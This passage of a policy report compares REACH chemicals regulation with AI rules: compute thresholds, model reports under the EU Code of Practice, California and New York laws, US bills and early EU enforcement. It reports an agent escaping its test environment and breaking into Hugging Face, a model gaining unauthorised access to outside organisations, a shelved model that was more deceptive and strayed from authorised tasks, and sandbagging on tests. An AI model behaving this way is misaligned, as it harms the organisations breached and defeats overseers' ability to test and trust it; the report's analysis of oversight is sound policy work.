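REACH uses tonnage to decide both which hazard studies a company must supply and whether it must assess exposure. An AI law could separate the two, using compute to decide which tests of a model's capabilities are required and the number of users to decide what evidence is required on how people use it. Each level would add requirements to those of the levels below it, as in Annexes VII to X of REACH. The figures here are illustrative.

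| Level | Compute | Added tests of capability | Monthly users | Added evidence on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²³ | Any test results the developer already has | Any | Intended uses |
| 2 | 10²⁴ | Automated tests of hacking skills and knowledge of weapons | 100,000 | A log of reported harms |
| 3 | 10²⁵ | Expert attempts to draw out dangerous skills | 10 million | Regular sampling for misuse |
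| 4 | 10²⁶ | Trials of whether the model helps people with dangerous tasks; independent repeats of earlier tests | 100 million | An independent study of harm to users |

The example model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would need the first three levels of capability tests even if only the developer's staff used it. A small model trained with 5 × 10²³ operations and built into 200 million phones would need just the lowest level of capability evidence but all four levels of evidence on use. The authorities would learn almost nothing about how people used the small model from a single ladder based on compute, or about the large model's capabilities from one based on users.

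The scheme would also need a rule for worrying results, like REACH's rule for positive mutation tests. A level 2 model that did unusually well on the automated weapons test could move straight to the expert tests. This would partly make up for improving efficiency, because the inexpensive automated test would identify a capable model even if it took little compute to train.

With four levels, developers would still have an incentive to stay just below a threshold, just as REACH gives companies a reason to stay at 99 tonnes. But a developer that stopped training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would avoid only the last group of tests, whereas one that stays below California's single threshold can avoid every duty in the law.

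### Whether the thresholds should move

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover any model with a particular dangerous capability should fall as training becomes more efficient, but one meant to cover only the few most advanced models may have to rise as companies spend more on computing.

A threshold that fell sixfold each year to match these gains would soon reach small developers. Starting from 10²⁵ operations, it would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year and 4.6 × 10²² after three, which is below the level at which the EU generally considers a model general-purpose. Fully testing every model above such a threshold would be a heavy burden, so the case for lowering it is much stronger if the first tests are cheap.

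Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, 机器之心 reports. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would impose costs on smaller developers and could give better-funded companies an advantage. He said the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

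Most of Anthropic's own 2026 models used less than ten times the proposed amount, so the hundredfold gap doesn't apply to them, though other companies may use more. Sacks's point about cost is stronger, because 10²⁵ operations will become cheaper every year. A revenue test like California's would address much of that concern by sparing small companies the heavier duties.

Legislators also have to decide who can change the compute threshold. The EU lets the Commission amend its threshold without a full new law, much as it can amend the technical annexes of REACH. California's final law leaves changes to the legislature. That protects companies from sudden changes, but with training efficiency improving sixfold a year, after a two-year delay a model trained at the threshold would be as capable as one that needed 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations at the start.

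### Compute as a first filter

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports compute thresholds only as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny", as quoted in the news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. It says regulators should also consider early evaluations of a model's risks and the model's effects once in use. According to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the report finds fixed thresholds both too narrow and too broad.

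Training compute is a defensible first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and most software companies can tell at once that they are far below the threshold. The filter does not have to measure danger accurately as long as a better test follows.

A threshold used as a filter has to be lower than one that immediately triggers expensive duties. If the filter wrongly includes a harmless model, the developer pays for a cheap test that the model passes, but if it misses a dangerous model, nobody may test that model at all.

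The EU's compute threshold works more like an initial filter than California's does. A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold can dispute the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. California's threshold determines whether a model is covered. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day need further legislation.

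### Alternatives to compute

Testing capability directly would be the most accurate approach, but a law can't limit the tests to dangerous models, because nobody knows which models are dangerous before testing them. The law still needs a simple measure, such as compute, to determine which models must undergo an initial test.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use pretraining loss to set limits on AI development. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training, so lower is better. Kaplan considers it a much better guide to capability than compute, but says it doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning.

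A limit based on loss could have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and let through o3, a stronger model. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3 had 0.902, so GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. But o3 scored higher, 149 to 137, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

Kaplan also argues that companies could manipulate loss more easily than a general capability score. Customers pay for capable models, not low loss, so a company that deliberately weakened its product would lose sales. This argument is weaker for dangerous skills. Few customers pay for help with pathogens, so a company could do a poor job of looking for that skill without losing business.

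Company size is easy to check from accounts, and a revenue test doesn't become obsolete as training gets more efficient. But revenue measures a company's ability to pay for tests, not the danger of its models. A new company could raise billions of dollars and train a leading model before it had earned $500 million. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would address this by also considering a company's valuation, the capital it has raised and its research spending. It would add a separate requirement based on what the company's systems can do.

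California may move away from size limits for some duties. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that a November 2026 state report recommended mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies. Such standards would cover companies below the threshold, but unless the state kept them light, they would impose large costs on companies whose models pose little risk.

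Designation by a regulator is the most flexible option. Under the AI Act, the Commission can consider a model's test results, size, number of users and whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This lets a regulator cover an efficient model that took little compute to train, or a modest one that millions of people rely on.

Designation takes time, though, and the regulator needs evidence before it can act, as national authorities did with old chemicals before REACH. If developers below the threshold don't have to submit even basic test results, the regulator may not learn which models to designate until someone has misused them.

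## Requiring AI developers to submit evidence on dangerous capabilities

The EU, California and New York all require the developers of the most advanced AI models to report on the dangers, but none of them makes a developer wait for approval before releasing a model. Some members of the US Congress have proposed requiring such approval.

The evidence comes mainly from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers present the results in a model report, along with the risks they see and the safeguards they have added.

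The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for AI does not mention REACH. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, identifies the EU's law on large online platforms as the closest precedent for enforcing the AI rules. The parallels this report draws with REACH are therefore analogies, and the Code's drafters may not have had chemicals regulation in mind.

### What developers must submit in December 2026

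| Rules | Evidence | When | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for companies that follow the Code of Practice | Model report to the European Commission's AI Office | At release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | No approval needed, but the Commission can seek a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California's SB 53 and, from 1 January 2027, New York's similar RAISE Act | Public report on the model | At release | Nobody under these laws |
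| White House accord | Reviews by external auditors | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | Nobody; the accord is voluntary |

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice explains how, and companies can choose whether to use it to comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Meta is the most prominent developer that has not. According to Christoph, the Commission has warned companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information.

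Under the Code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Its model report has to include:

- why it considers the risks acceptable, and what would change that conclusion
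- all relevant test results, how it ran the tests, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each
- its safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators

The developer must finish its assessment before release. The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days after release if it thinks the developer is acting in good faith and the developer has already sent its reasons for going ahead. People may therefore have been using the model for three weeks when the AI Office receives the full report, whereas ECHA gets three weeks to check a chemical dossier before sale.

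A developer must update the report if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must also send an update every six months, with a few exceptions. REACH sets no fixed interval for updates.

In California, a developer must publish its report by the time it releases a new model, and large developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law forbids materially false statements about those risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not include an official review of the report before release. Illinois's law also centres on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

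OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 3 December the government and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The companies hire the auditors themselves, much as chemical companies choose and pay the laboratories that test their products.

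### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The model meets government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary does not block it |
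| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government approves the model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |

The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally and before releasing it. The MONITOR Act is closest to a licence. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests the government already has some informal influence over releases.

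None of the three proposals is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, with one Republican backer. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, had sponsors from both parties, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation explains that this version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

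### Checking reports for quality

Before a chemical goes on sale, REACH lets ECHA check that a dossier is complete but not that its data are adequate. The AI Act has no such restriction, so the AI Office can question the substance of a model report as soon as it arrives. If the information is inadequate, Article 92 allows the office to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the source code.

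The EU's AI rules have a weakness similar to REACH's. Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice requires the AI Office to check a developer's report before the model is released, even for completeness. California's law has the same gap. The SAFE AI Act would close it by having government staff do the testing, and the MONITOR Act would close it by requiring approval before release.

A simple completeness check would also achieve less for AI. ECHA can easily see that a dossier lacks a 90-day study because the law lists that study. The Code instead calls for "state-of-the-art" evaluations that suit the model and the risk. A reviewer has to judge what good testing would have involved before deciding whether a required test is missing.

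The small number of frontier models makes that kind of review feasible. ECHA has checked less than a quarter of some 68,500 registrations, but the experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it. If 15 developers each released four models a year, and a thorough review took four people six weeks, reviewing all 60 reports would take about 32 full-time staff, each working 45 weeks a year. Six-monthly updates would add to the work.

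The same experts warned that the EU's compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. If the AI Office received 300 reports a year, it would need about 160 reviewers on the same assumptions. The experts wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Christoph cites a more recent report recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

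### Substitutes for new tests

The Code's nearest equivalent to read-across is its lighter treatment of "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer compares a new model with an earlier one, called a safe reference model. For each risk, it has to show that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm
- the new model scores no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk
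- it knows of no other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous

The developer must still submit a model report and justify the comparison, but it does not need outside evaluators, a public summary or updates every six months.

In AI, this weakness mainly affects models behind the frontier. Chemical companies rely on read-across even for the most important studies, but the Code's exception doesn't cover models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors.

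Small differences could still add up. A model that qualifies for the exception can apparently become the reference for the next one, once the AI Office has its report. If each model scored 2% higher than the last, the tenth successor would score about 22% higher than the original. The Code calls for a safety margin to account for uncertainty but does not limit how many times developers can repeat this process.

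A developer can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must explain this in the report and account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This exception leaves a smaller gap than a waiver under REACH, because the developer must still run its own tests. But developers could use it often if few qualified evaluators exist.

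### Models released before the rules

The AI Act gives existing products a shorter grace period than the ten years REACH allowed for many chemicals. Article 111, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, gives models released before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The delay matters less for AI because developers replace their leading models quickly. A solvent from 1990 may still be a major product, but few people will choose a 2025 model over a much better one from 2027. The main exceptions are models that people have downloaded or built into other products.

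However, the old models could justify less testing of newer ones. The Code allows a developer to use a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 as a safe reference for a newer model, even if the developer never completed the full assessment for the old one. The developer must know enough about the old model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

In the United States, most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay the proposal's biggest problem, given how fast AI advances.

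### What the public can read

The public would see less of an EU model report than of a REACH dossier, whose toxicity study results are always public. The Code requires developers to publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and developers may remove commercially sensitive information.

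The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security laws require them. The Office has to respect confidentiality, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a test is missing or just unpublished. California's law makes more information public because the company has to post its report on its website, though it can redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger public safety.

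Secrecy is easier to justify for some AI evidence than for toxicity data, because a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same. That is a good reason to withhold methods and some outputs, but not to hide whether a developer ran a test or which organisation checked the results.

The Code partly makes up for this by giving outsiders access to models after release. Developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. But developers don't have to provide this access for "similarly safe or safer" models. REACH gives outsiders no equivalent right to inspect the full studies.

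### Withdrawing a model

ECHA can't revoke a company's registration for ignoring an order for better data. The European Commission has a much stronger power over AI models. According to the Commission's *Article 93*, it may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". Developers that refuse risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission imposes these fines itself, so they don't vary between countries as REACH penalties do.

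Article 93 does not make clear whether poor evidence alone would justify withdrawing a model. It lets the Commission ask developers to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but does not mention Article 55, which requires them to evaluate models with systemic risk. The Commission can demand safeguards if its own evaluation raises serious concern about a model. An inadequate report might therefore lead first to requests for information and an official evaluation, and only later to any restriction.

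The European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these are not enough. The Office followed that pattern in the first months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | It sends developers its first formal requests for information |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman says it can recall models "in extreme cases" |
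| 14 October | Euronews reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal cases against both companies could open in December or January |

The August entry comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and the September entry comes from Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays the Bloomberg report.

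The cases concern incidents from the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

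Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. It might not, because much of the Act applies to models on the market, and at least the OpenAI agent was still being tested. REACH is broader in this respect because it covers manufacture as well as sale. An AI developer has to give the AI Office a model report only when it releases the model, although the Code calls for managing risks throughout development.

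A recall may also come too late for a model that developers have offered for download, because no authority can retrieve every copy. The power to recall such models is a poor substitute for checking them before release.

### Why AI test results are harder to trust

Most toxicity studies follow standard methods from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Two competent laboratories that run the same 90-day study should get broadly similar results. AI capability tests have no comparable set of agreed methods, and their results depend heavily on how hard the tester tries.

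Suppose a model completes a dangerous hacking task in 5% of attempts. A single test has a 95% chance of missing this ability, while 100 tests have a 99% chance of producing at least one success. Better tools, more computing time or further training could raise the success rate. The Code therefore requires developers to try at least as hard as the people likely to misuse the model. It suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days.

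Unlike a chemical, an AI model may also recognise a test and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code tells developers to reduce the risk of such deception, but even an honest and complete report could be wrong if the model hid its abilities.

Reviewers therefore need more than a summary. If a model shows signs of sandbagging in 1% of test runs, five random samples have a 5% chance of including such a run. About 300 samples would raise the chance to 95%. The AI Office can ask for more samples under the Code, and it can repeat tests itself under Article 92.

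### How complete the reports are

Nobody has measured the completeness of AI developers' reports as thoroughly as the German agencies measured that of REACH dossiers. The available studies cover what developers publish, and those from 2025 predate the AI Office's enforcement powers.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) scored developers out of 100 on how much they disclosed about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition changed the criteria and added companies, so the fall doesn't show that every company became more secretive. The index also covers subjects such as training data, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a company failed to test for dangerous capabilities.

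The *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, is more directly relevant. It found that only three of seven developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism. In November 2025 the institute followed up with *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, which compares eight developers' use of outside testers, with the Code's requirements as a reference.

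Reports that do include tests may not describe them well enough for anyone to judge the results. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard, STREAM, for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers would explain, among other things, how they drew out the model's abilities. Such a standard would give reviewers of AI models something closer to the study summaries in a REACH dossier, though it could not establish that a developer had chosen the right tests.

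None of these results is equivalent to the share of REACH dossiers that break the law, because many of the disclosures were voluntary. The full reports sent to the AI Office may be much better than the public versions, but outsiders can't check.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

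The case shows that a developer's own tests can stop a valuable product without a government order. It is weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities, since the reported problem was the model's behaviour, not its knowledge of weapons. OpenAI also set the standard and decided whether the model met it. Another developer could have released a model with the same results.

If developers had been required to report only at release, regulators would have received no model report on GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI never released it. They would see reports only on models that developers had already judged acceptable. The SAFE AI Act would require reports before wide internal use, so regulators could learn about serious problems in models that never reach the public.

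### Arguments over submission before release

In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the US Senate to require independent evaluations before companies use or release advanced models. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they argue that voluntary disclosure reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The incidents that summer support their demand for tests before internal use, because at least one agent caused harm before its developer had finished testing it.

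Testing before release also puts the work on the organisation that knows the model best and profits from it. The extra cost should be modest for companies that already follow the Code, because they have to do most of the tests anyway. It would be higher for developers that now do little testing, but the authorities also know least about those developers' models.

Delay is a stronger objection to pre-market approval for AI than for chemicals. If approval took 60 days and a developer replaced its leading model every 120 days, each model would wait for approval half as long as it served as the company's best product. A 60-day wait matters much less for a solvent that stays on sale for decades. Regulators could shorten the delay by reviewing evidence during development, for example through government evaluators working inside the company. Requiring developers to submit evidence, but letting them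 release models without waiting for approval, would cause less delay. However, it would not stop a dangerous release unless someone read the evidence in time.

Confidentiality is a problem even if the public never sees the reports. The reports can describe new training methods and weaknesses in safeguards, so a regulator holding them from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies. That risk is a reason for strict security and for examining the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, but it is a weak reason to keep the evidence from regulators altogether.

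A shortage of expertise may be the hardest problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for assessment before release would be limited by the capacity of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. An understaffed regulator could delay safe models or approve dangerous ones without understanding them. Christoph has similar concerns about the AI Office and adds that few independent evaluators can assess frontier models. The Code's drafters recommended higher pay and faster hiring, citing the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited experts from leading AI companies.

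The institute suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. This argument favours the SAFE AI Act's approach over those of the other two bills. Private assessment might be easier to expand, but assessors chosen and paid by developers have a reason to avoid upsetting them.

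Some lawmakers and researchers favour rules that don't depend on a regulator approving each model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Liability for severe harm would give companies another reason to test carefully, though the Institute for Security and Technology notes that legislators would still have to turn the principle into a workable standard. Courts can award damages only after the harm has happened, and a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.
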